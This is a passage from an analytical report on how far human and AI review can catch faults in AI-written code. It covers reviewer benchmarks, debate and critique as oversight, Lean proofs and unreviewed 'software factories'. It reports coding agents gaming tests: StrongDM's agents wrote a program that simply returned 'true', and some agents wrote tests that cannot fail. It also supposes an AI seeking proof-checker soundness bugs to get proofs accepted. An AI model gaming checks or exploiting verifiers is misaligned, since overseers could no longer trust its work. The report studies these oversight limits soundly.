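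A recurring complaint is that AI-written code looks too good. Experienced reviewers associate clean, conventional code with a careful author, and several writers say that polish makes them less watchful. Before AI, judging code by its style was a reasonable shortcut, because programmers who didn't understand a problem often wrote messy code. A language model can write a serious fault in the same tidy style as everything else, so reviewers can no longer infer much from the style.

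Another complaint is that nobody can explain why the code is the way it is. A reviewer who finds an odd line in a colleague's work can ask what it is for. With AI-written code, one writer says, "you're reconstructing intent". Agarwal and colleagues propose that this makes review slower and less effective, because a reviewer who doesn't know what the code should do has nothing to compare it with. The developer who gave the instructions can often explain the code's overall purpose, but perhaps not the reason for a particular line.

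Some programmers have reacted by becoming more suspicious. One compares AI to a very confident junior developer and reads every line "like it's a puzzle". Agarwal and colleagues suggest that such scepticism can make up for the misleading polish, though it takes time. But scepticism helps most when the reviewer knows enough to work out whether the code is correct.

### Relying on experts one cannot match

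People who are more optimistic about human confirmation point out that it has never required the reviewer to be as expert as the person whose work is reviewed. Managers approve designs they could not have drawn, judges weigh forensic evidence and patients consent to operations. They can do this because they can check an expert's track record, get a second opinion and ask questions.

This is a good argument for using AI, but a weaker one for treating the person who approves its work as a safeguard. A patient who chooses a surgeon with an excellent record is less likely to suffer a botched operation, but would not notice the surgeon's mistake and stop it. In the earlier formula, choosing by record lowers the share of harmful outputs but does not change the detection rate. People are also not especially good at catching human advisers' errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents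 Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI.

#### Track records

Track records carry over best to AI, and in one respect they work better for it than for people, because an organisation can test a model on thousands of past cases with known answers, which it could never do with a surgeon. It needs to repeat the test after every update, since a new version may fail on different kinds of cases.

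But a track record can't be built faster than outcomes arrive. Lijo's audit rule requires 299 consecutive faultless results to support the claim that an error rate is at most 1%. A model can produce that many in an afternoon if the questions have known answers. But if plans take five years to show whether they succeeded, an organisation that adopts 20 a year would need about 20 years, during which it would have replaced the model many times. Success with short plans is some evidence about long ones, but not about faults that appear only in the eighth year.

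#### Second opinions

Second opinions remain fully useful when the reviewer lacks the expertise to judge the work but someone else has it. A manager who can't judge a chemical analysis, for example, can send it to a chemist. As with any second check, the chemist should work independently of the first answer, and the organisation has to be willing to pay for the chemist's time.

If the AI's work is beyond every available expert, only another AI can give a second opinion. A copy of the same model is likely to share its blind spots, and how far different models can avoid this is a separate question. *AI Consilium* also warns that a plausible second opinion may itself mislead a physician. A reviewer who receives two conflicting opinions and can judge neither at least knows that something needs investigating. If the opinions agree, the reviewer can't tell whether both are right or share a fault.

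#### Questioning

Questioning an AI has some advantages over questioning a person. The reviewer can continue for as long as they like, and can ask the same question in several fresh sessions to see whether the answers agree, which a court cannot do with a witness.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports some encouraging results from a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model. General cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, and AMIE corrected these when asked about them. Cardiologists who used AMIE also made fewer errors overall. However, the cardiologists had to suspect a statement before they could ask about it, and the 6.5% excludes any fabrication they all overlooked. A retraction also helps a reviewer without expertise only if the model is more likely to retract false statements than true ones, rather than backing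 down whenever someone sounds doubtful.

A model's answers can also mislead a reviewer. A human expert who is out of their depth may hesitate or contradict themselves, which even a lay listener can notice. A language model can defend a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and lay participants in the study by Xu and colleagues lost the most accuracy when the model fluently defended a wrong answer. Its explanation for a choice may also be a plausible reconstruction rather than the actual reason.

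Questions work better when the reviewer can check the answers without trusting the model. A reviewer who can't judge a ten-year maintenance plan can ask the model which measurements would show within six months that the plan's assumptions about corrosion are wrong, and have a technician take those measurements. An early reading could expose a bad assumption while there is still time to change the plan, but it would not help with a fault that gives no sign until the pipe fails.

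## Can AI reviewers make human confirmation reliable?

People who expect better tools to make human confirmation reliable usually have in mind an AI reviewer, a system that checks another author's output and reports faults or a verdict. It would read everything, and the person would check only what it flags. The best AI reviewers now find most of the known bugs in realistic tests, including many that human reviewers missed. There is much less evidence that their reports help people stop serious faults.

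### The case for AI reviewers

Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that the tools that produce the extra code are also the best help in keeping up with it. Osmani, who maintains popular open-source projects, has AI agents sort batches of incoming pull requests and says this has changed how he spends his time. He reports that GitHub's AI reviewer has completed more than 60 million reviews and that over a fifth of reviews on the site involve an agent.

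An AI reviewer removes the limit that human reading time places on review. By the end of its year, the team in the earlier worked example had 91 changes a week and was 64 hours short of the time needed to read them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduces a tool that takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 per review, so it could read all 91 changes for roughly $1,400 to $2,300 a week. It would read the last change as carefully as the first, and the engineers could spend their 60 hours on the parts that need judgement.

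The tool uses several agents, and works in these steps:

1. When someone opens a pull request, the system starts a team of agents, with more of them for a large or complex change.
2. The agents search for bugs in parallel.
3. They check each suspected bug and discard those that look like false alarms.
4. The system ranks the remaining bugs by severity.
5. It posts a summary and attaches comments to specific lines. A person then decides whether to approve the change, which the tool cannot do.

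Having agents search in parallel raises the detection rate, because they miss partly different bugs. It also multiplies false alarms, so the checking step matters. But if that step discards a real bug, the person is never told about it.

Anthropic runs the tool on nearly all of its own pull requests. The share receiving substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54% since the tool was introduced. It reports issues in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, 7.5 on average, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines. Engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. It once flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer said they would not have noticed the problem.

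These figures show how often the tool comments and how rarely engineers object, but not how many bugs it misses, so they don't give a detection rate. An engineer who ignores a wrong comment also may not bother to mark it as wrong.

An AI reviewer can make useful comments most of the time and still miss most bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the bugs. Qodo, which sells a competing reviewer, tested Anthropic's tool and found much the same pattern in a milder form. The tool's findings were usually right, but it found 52% of the known issues, compared with 60% for Qodo's standard configuration. Qodo designed the test, so the ranking deserves some suspicion.

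### How many faults do AI reviewers find?

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) present CRBugBench, the most informative test for this purpose. They traced 1,000 confirmed bugs in open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, then had AI reviewers examine those pull requests without telling them about the bugs. A reviewer got credit if one of its top five comments identified the bug.

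In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, SecPRBench, with 265 security vulnerabilities in widely used software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A reviewer got credit only if it explained the actual cause of the vulnerability.

| Known faults | AI reviewer | Share found | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench, bugs that people caught before merging | Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 4.9 |
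| CRBugBench, bugs that people found only after merging | Claude Opus 5 | 64.2% | 2.8 |
| SecPRBench, best of eight models | Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 4.6 |
| SecPRBench, weakest of eight models | MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 1.5 |
| CR-Bench-v2, best system | GPT-5-mini with self-critique | 33.7% | 1.5 |

The factors assume that somebody acts on every correct finding.

The second row is the best evidence for the optimists. Those bugs had already got past whatever review the project carried out, and the AI reviewer caught 64.2% of them. Suppose a human reviewer stops 80% of harmful changes, reducing the number that get through by a factor of 5. If an AI reviewer catches the same 64.2% of the rest, only about 7% of harmful changes get through, a combined reduction by a factor of about 14.

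That is probably too optimistic for most organisations. The open-source projects are public, so the later fixes may have been in a model's training data. On 800 tasks from a company's private code, which was not in any model's training data, performance dropped by up to 25.5%, though those bugs also more often required knowledge of the wider project. The AI reviewers did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that depended on code elsewhere, which people also find hard. Tests of this kind also cannot include bugs that nobody has found yet.

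AI reviewers have improved quickly. The best result on CRBugBench rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. On SecPRBench, GPT-6 Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that its predecessor missed, and missed only four that its predecessor found. Better models seem to matter more than using more agents. Yang, He and colleagues gained 4.7% from a multi-agent design at 5.55 times the cost, but 5.8% from prompting a single agent to explore more, at 1.1 times the cost.

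In 68% of the cases where a model failed to identify a vulnerability, it still reported a different fault in a file that contained the vulnerability. For example, a nine-line change to the program curl left it using memory it had already released. All eight models commented on the right file, but four of them said the memory was never released. A person who receives such a report will look in the right file but may repair the wrong fault and approve the change.

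### How many false alarms come with them?

An AI reviewer can find more faults by reporting more suspicions, but this also produces more false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured both effects on short programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. All the programs had passed the visible tests, but 110 failed hidden ones. A reviewer from a different company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs when it read each one once. After eight readings, it had flagged 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. Twenty readings by three families of models raised these figures to 48.2% and 36.0%.

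If 1% of 2,000 programs are faulty, eight readings at these rates would flag 6 of the 20 faulty programs and about 317 correct ones. Only one in 54 flagged programs would be faulty, so the person checking them would again be searching for rare targets.

Dong chose hard cases, since the visible tests would have caught easier faults. Adding one sentence to the instructions, telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover, raised the number of faulty programs flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. False alarms probably increased as well.

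False alarms are common in ordinary use too. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined developers' responses to CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, and classed 35.8% of the issues it raised as false positives. On SecPRBench, Anthropic's specialised security system increased Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate from 73.8% to 81.5%, but also raised the number of findings per change from 2.5 to 8.4. The system found six vulnerabilities that no model had found in ordinary review, but in each case someone still had to pick the correct finding out of 14 to 32.

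### Do AI reports help people find more faults?

The benchmarks test AI reviewers alone, so they don't measure whether the reviewers' reports help a person do better. Researchers have mostly studied that question as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

#### Written critiques

One approach is to have a model write a critique of an answer for a person to consider. In early work, critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the models sometimes invented problems. CriticGPT, a 2024 model that criticises code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

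*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment with 29 professional developers, some of whom started from a review written by ChatGPT. According to a summary by Yang, He and colleagues, these developers found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) explains that this was because they concentrated on the places the AI review mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. A current model would point to better places, but developers would then have less reason to look beyond them.

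In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for a form of help without this drawback. Paid raters and an AI fact-checker each judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. The researchers then ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used agreement among the runs to measure its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to the raters and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

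Overall accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when raters also saw the search results and quotations the AI had collected. But when they saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they followed the verdict too often and did worse than unaided raters where the AI was wrong. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends that coding agents present evidence people can interpret, such as visual previews.

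This is the clearest case of people and AI together beating either alone. But based on the published accuracies, the AI made about 236 errors and was confident about roughly 125 of them. Those sentences never went to a person, so even better raters could not have caught those errors. An AI reviewer that points people to the places it is unsure of has the same weakness.

Assistance also stopped helping the raters in a later round, when they had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time without it. The evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and verdicts with confidence scores now reduced it. Dividing the work by confidence still helped, giving an overall accuracy of 90.3%.

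#### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The method was proposed in 2018 in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. In early experiments, debate helped mainly when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. When judges could see everything, it helped little or not at all. Code reviewers can usually see everything too, but they have too little time or skill to judge the whole program.

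*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Each chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one side, which could be the wrong one.

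Hearing both sides protects people somewhat against a persuasive AI, but it is a weak barrier. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the share of wrong answers fell only by a factor of 1.4. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Because one of the two statements was always false, the experiment also can't show how often debate would lead people to reject good work.

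*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) did measure false alarms, though with AI judges instead of people. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. In three of five model pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points with the critic, while the judge rejected about as many correct ones as without it. A single critique brought nearly all of the benefit, which suggests that organisations can skip the rest of the debate.

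In the other two pairings, debate did not help. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge largely stopped checking claims once a critic was involved. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing both conditions before relying on a critic. With only five pairings, they can't be sure that these conditions determine whether debate helps, but both plausibly apply to human judges too.

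#### Will the help keep up?

Elasky and colleagues review earlier research which found that better models are better critics but also make subtler mistakes. That research also found that four methods of oversight all worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger. The rapid gains on CRBugBench don't show whether AI reviewers can keep up, because the bugs stayed the same while the reviewers improved. In practice, the code under review will change too, and the faults in next year's AI-written code may be harder to find.

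People may also become unnecessary as judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that read debates were right 78.5% of the time, and human judges were right 70.1% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to help people who already know an AI is usually right, and nearly everyone who reviews a good coding agent's output knows this.

### Do the AI author and the AI reviewer miss the same faults?

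If the same model writes and reviews code, it may overlook its mistakes for the same reasons it made them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) adds that without an outside description of what the code should do, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Suppose nobody specified which time zone a scheduling program should use, and the model wrote it to use local time. The reviewer can check that the program handles local time correctly, but not whether local time was the right choice.

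Models also seem to favour their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own code changes as more correct than identical changes attributed to other models.

The usual remedies are to start the review in a fresh session, so that the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that produced the code, or to use a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested both on 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. A fresh session alone made no significant difference. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. The records of Claude's reviews also lack the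 raw output, so this part of the experiment is hard to check.

Using a different model as the reviewer can even make results worse, and in one study the reviewer's skill mattered more than its independence. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 correct each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Claude's corrections raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that worked from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's corrections lowered the share of Claude's that worked from 91.4% to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 broke more working programs than it repaired.

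On SecPRBench, Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each missed between 58 and 67 of the 265 vulnerabilities. If their misses had been unrelated, the three models together would have missed only three or four. Together they missed 27, so their combined risk reduction factor was about 10 instead of 76. Adding five more models reduced the misses to 23, for a factor of 11.5.

The shared misses may come from blind spots the models have in common from their training, but some vulnerabilities may also be hard for anyone to find, and the AI judge that scored the answers may have been too strict about some of them. The cause matters little for a safety case, since the organisation gets a factor of about 10 regardless.

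Public records of real projects cannot show how much it helps to have a different model review AI-written code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that these records usually name the product that reviewed a change but not the underlying model. It proposes planting known faults in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the model that wrote the code, a related model and an independent one.

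Using a different model as the reviewer helps least when the request was incomplete. Three families of models in Dong's study failed to flag 57 of the faulty programs, and two AI raters judged that in 44 of those cases the description left unclear what the program should do. The person who made the request may know what was intended, and that knowledge is probably the most valuable thing a human reviewer can add.

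### Which component is the barrier?

Once an AI reviewer reads everything, harm can get through in two ways. The person may approve a change despite a correct warning, or may approve a harmful change because there was no warning. The overall detection rate is therefore:

d = a × k + (1 − a) × h

Here, a is the share of harmful outputs that the AI reviewer flags, k is the share of correct flags that the person acts on, and h is the share of unflagged harmful outputs that the person catches. The table uses the overall CRBugBench result for a and illustrative values for k and h.

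| Arrangement | a | k | h | Detection rate | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 | – | 0.5 | 50% | 2.0 |
| AI reviewer blocks whatever it flags, no person | 0.72 | 1 | 0 | 72% | 3.6 |
| Person decides and still reads everything carefully | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 79% | 4.7 |
| Person decides but looks only where the AI points | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 66% | 3.0 |
| AI reviewer blocks, person reads the rest carefully | 0.72 | 1 | 0.5 | 86% | 7.1 |

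A person who looks only at the flagged places makes the system less safe than the AI reviewer alone, because they dismiss some correct warnings and catch almost nothing else. It is plausible that the person catches only 5% of the harmful outputs the AI misses (h = 0.05), because testers caught roughly that share of the dangerous commands that Claude Code's automatic classifier had let through. To make up for dismissing one correct warning in ten, the person would have to catch at least 26% of the harmful outputs the AI missed. If the AI reviewer improved enough to flag 90% of harmful outputs, the person would have to catch 90% of the rest.

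In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 46% of developers worried that over-reliance on AI makes reviews shallower. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up, and some left notes to assure code authors that a person had been involved.

An organisation can avoid the worst case by not letting people dismiss a serious warning with a click. In the system Dong tested, software computes the verdict from the findings, and a project can choose whether a serious finding by the AI blocks the change or goes to a person. Blocking also holds up changes because of false alarms, and at the rates Dong measured, few teams would tolerate it for every change. It is easier to justify for a small set of dangerous faults, where a delay is minor compared with the harm the fault could cause.

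Pereira and colleagues advise using AI reviewers to assist people rather than to decide what gets merged, because the best systems they tested found only a third of the bugs. This low detection rate is a good reason not to treat a clean report as proof that a change is safe, though this matters less for the better reviewers on CRBugBench. People still catch problems that these systems miss. Claude Opus 5 missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), several leading tools found only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

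A safety case should therefore credit the AI reviewer with the faults it flags and the person only with those they catch without a warning. The benchmarks provide estimates of a but not of k or h, because no person takes part in them. An organisation can measure k and h by planting faults and counting the person's catches separately for flagged and unflagged faults.

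## Can tests and formal proofs reduce what a person has to check?

A clean report from an AI reviewer is only as trustworthy as the AI that wrote it. Some optimists therefore want the AI to supply evidence that a much simpler program can check, such as a formal proof or test results. A person would confirm the specification, a precise statement of what the output must do, instead of reading the output. Proofs can replace that reading extremely well when somebody can write down the whole specification. Tests take less work and suit more kinds of software, but passing them is much weaker evidence that the output meets the specification.

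### How a proof checker works

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013, is a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents it as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, since no researcher can personally verify every result. A proof goes through these steps:

1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language.
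2. A person or an AI writes a proof, usually as a series of short commands.
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete chain of logical steps.
4. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks that every step follows from fixed rules and rejects the proof if one doesn't.

A proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author. This can save a lot of reading. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, describes a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic generated. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need more than 20 working years to read the proof, but the theorem takes about two lines to state.

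The person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what was meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean's kernel would reveal that mistake by rejecting any proof of the statement, but it would accept a valid proof of a statement that is true but different from the intended one. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls the result a theorem that is "true and off target". The AI may also write the statement itself. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the startup Axiom's system translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean before proving it.

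Some statements are far too long to check at a glance. Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

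The person must also make sure that the proof contains no unwanted assumptions. In Lean, authors can leave a step unproved with the placeholder "sorry", or add their own axioms. noze also warns about a command that has the compiler do part of the verification, so people have to trust more code. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so this check takes little judgement.

The kernel can have faults too. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). The other came to light after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The developers said they pushed a fix within an hour of the report, according to their account as quoted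 by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

An honest mistake is very unlikely to exploit such a bug, but an AI determined to get its proof accepted might search for one. A second checker gives only partial protection, because two checkers that rarely fail together by chance can still fail together when someone looks for a way past both. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) notes that a separate checker called nanoda did not share the second bug. However, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

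### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. The manuscripts reported solutions or progress on 372 problems, and about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

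None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step, so the case illustrates well what a proof checker is for. But it is weak evidence that the checked papers are more reliable, because all three withdrawals came from one error. More than half the papers lacked Lean code, so a single error would probably have occurred in that group even if the checked papers were no more reliable.

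The release also shows how easily readers can misunderstand "checked in Lean". By Xena's count, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 results does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems. Xena expects the other results to hold up, but by mid-November nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers.

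### A correct program for the wrong specification

The same problem can be dangerous in software. Take the hydrogen shutdown from the bunkering design, which should stop the fuel when the concentration exceeds 4%. An engineer asks an AI for a program and a proof that the program shuts everything down whenever the sensor reading, in whole percent, is above 4. The AI could return this:

```
def shutdown (reading : Nat) : Bool := true

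theorem safe : ∀ r : Nat, r > 4 → shutdown r = true := by
  intro r h
  rfl
```

The first line defines a program that shuts down regardless of the reading. The theorem is that it shuts down for every reading above 4, which is true, so Lean accepts the proof. Operators would notice the problem immediately because no fuel would flow.

Suppose the engineer adds a second requirement, that the program must not shut down at readings of 4 or less. The always-on version now fails, and any program that passes gives the right answer for every possible reading. But the specification covers only the sensor's readings, not the gas in the room, so if the sensor breaks and reports 0, the pumps keep running while the room fills with hydrogen. A failed level sensor contributed to the Buncefield fire in a similar way.

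Someone who knows that sensors fail could spot this omission by reading two requirements, without looking at the code. But a person who doesn't think of sensor failure will confirm the specification, and the proof will only make them more confident. The proof also saves very little reading here, because the specification is about as long as the program. Proofs save the most reading when a short requirement governs a long program.

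In favourable cases, the person and the proof checker can complement each other. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 80% of harmful outputs violate the specification and the other 20% satisfy it because the specification itself is wrong. If the checker stops every output that violates the specification, harm becomes five times rarer. If the person also notices half of the specification errors, harm becomes ten times rarer than it was with neither check. A person in this role would add much more than the testers who approved commands alongside Claude Code's classifier, because they would be looking for errors in the specification, which the proof checker can't detect.

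### AI-written software with proofs

AI can now prove properties of realistic software. In a March 2026 talk, de Moura (*Lean*, 2026) described how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a compression library, from C to Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. People in the field had not expected this to be possible yet.

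Compression suits this approach unusually well. Its central requirement, that decompressing a compressed file must return the original, fits in one sentence, and the existing library and its tests show how everything else should behave. But a program that leaves every file unchanged would meet that requirement without compressing anything. The requirement also sets no limit on how much time or memory the program may use.

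A proof about a program also assumes that the software the program depends on works. In April 2026, commenters on Hacker News (2026) discussed a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs need when they run. One pointed out that the fault did not affect the kernel, which checks proofs. This is reassuring for mathematicians, who need only the kernel to check their proofs, but less so for anyone who wants to run a proved program in a safety system.

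### What passing tests shows

Most software has no formal proof of correctness, and its developers rely on tests, which give little evidence of how it handles inputs that nobody tried. When an AI writes both the program and the tests, it may write tests that can't fail.

A good test of a fix should fail on the old code and pass on the new. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for slow programs. Agents altered tests in more than a third of the fixes, but only one fix in nine included a test of performance. In most of the merged fixes that came with tests, those tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the fix had worked. An organisation can detect such tests automatically by running each new test on the old code.

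Even good tests leave out much of what maintainers look for. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade solutions to real programming tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. Nearly all the changes had passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about half of the ones that passed, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their verdicts. The adjustment matters because the maintainers also rejected 32% of the original human fixes, all of which had already been merged.

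Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke something else or failed to solve the problem, so a rejected change was not necessarily harmful. The agents also had only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would get. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the best. OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict, because those written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions.

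Many reviewers don't treat passing tests as enough for AI-written code. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers said they would be less willing to accept a change without asking for an explanation if an AI had written it, even when the change had passed all automatic checks. The largest gap was for refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does. For these changes, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's version and 21 were more willing. Tests should be most useful for refactoring because the old behaviour is the specification, so these reviewers may doubt that the tests cover all of that behaviour.

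Automatic checks can still take over some of the reviewer's work. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (October 2026) used AI agents to turn one team's past review comments into 57 checks. The agents then applied these to about 500 merged pull requests and found around 700 problems.

| Kind of problem | Raised in review by a person or a bot | Raised by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Matters of judgement, such as concurrency | 75% | 43% |
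| Style | 32% | 22% |
| Missing tests | 14% | 9% |
| Problems suited to fixed automatic checks | 10% | 5% |

People did best on matters of judgement and worst on the mechanical problems that machines find easily, which supports dividing the work between people and machines. The figure for judgement is probably too high, because the checks came from the same reviewers' comments. The missed problems seem to have done little damage. Cate could trace 345 of them, and later bug fixes touched the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected for other new code. The follow-up lasted six weeks at most, but it suggests that such checks may mainly free people's attention rather than prevent serious faults.

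### Software that nobody reads

A few companies have gone further and stopped reading the code. In a "software factory", people decide what to build, and AI agents write, test and release it. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes one at StrongDM whose rules forbid people to write or review code. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) notes that the team was building software to manage user permissions, which is among the last things one would expect to go unreviewed.

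StrongDM's agents soon cheated on ordinary tests, for example by writing a program that simply returned "true". The team responded by writing scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish. It often stored them where the coding agents couldn't see them. An AI judge estimates how many of the resulting runs would satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of six online services, including Slack and Google Docs, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without disturbing the real services.

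Testing on that scale can provide strong evidence about ordinary use. About 3,000 independent runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand, provided the AI judge recognises failures. But this figure applies only to the kinds of use the scenarios cover. The worst faults in permission software let an attacker in, and an attacker will try things that appear in no scenario.

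The tests may also contain the same mistakes as the code. As Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out, no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that validated it or built the imitation service. If agents misread a service's documentation in the same way when writing the product and building the imitation, the scenarios will pass but the product will fail on the real service. StrongDM reduces this risk by requiring its imitations to work with widely used public client libraries, which come from outside the factory.

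McCarthy gives no figures for faults, so we can't tell how well this works. OpenAI has also built a product in which no code was written by hand, including the tests. Lopopolo (2026) estimates in *Harness engineering* that this took a tenth of the usual time. The product was an internal beta, so its faults probably mattered less than those in a public release.

HumanLayer, which sells an AI coding platform, tried a software factory and gave up. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) reports that the company let agents work for about four months while nobody read the code. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer's summary of a talk by HumanLayer's founder, Dex Horthy, the agents eventually met a problem they couldn't solve, and Horthy had to investigate a codebase he no longer knew. Horthy argues that tests can confirm that a repair works but miss a design choice that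 causes trouble months later. HumanLayer began the experiment in July 2025 with much weaker models than today's, so its failure doesn't show that the approach would fail now.

Full software factories remain rare. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* names StrongDM as one of only a few companies to have written publicly about running one. At PostHog, agents write about 70% of pull requests, and people at least skim 80% of those. Osmani would let agents work unattended only where checks take little effort, run often and are hard to fake. One example is a nightly job that fixes a single kind of minor fault and submits a small change. He would still have people read code for logins and billing, where a mistake has serious consequences.

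Some developers control the requirements instead of the code. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) says he writes the requirements and tries out the finished program himself, but reads none of the code. He expects the next bottleneck to be keeping the requirements accurate at this speed of development, and says he has not fully solved this problem.

The earlier example of a team whose code output triples in a year shows how soon that bottleneck could arrive. If the team read only specifications, each a tenth as long as its code, it would run out of reading time after about two years and five months rather than after four months. This assumes people can check a line of specification as quickly as a line of code, but they may well be slower because they also have to think about what is missing.

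### How IEC 61508 treats tools that write code

Safety engineers already rely on programs whose output hardly anyone inspects, such as compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sorts development tools into three classes according to what a fault in the tool could do. It does not cover language models specifically, so the last column is an interpretation.

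| Class | What a fault in the tool could do | Ordinary example | AI-related example |
|---|---|---|---|
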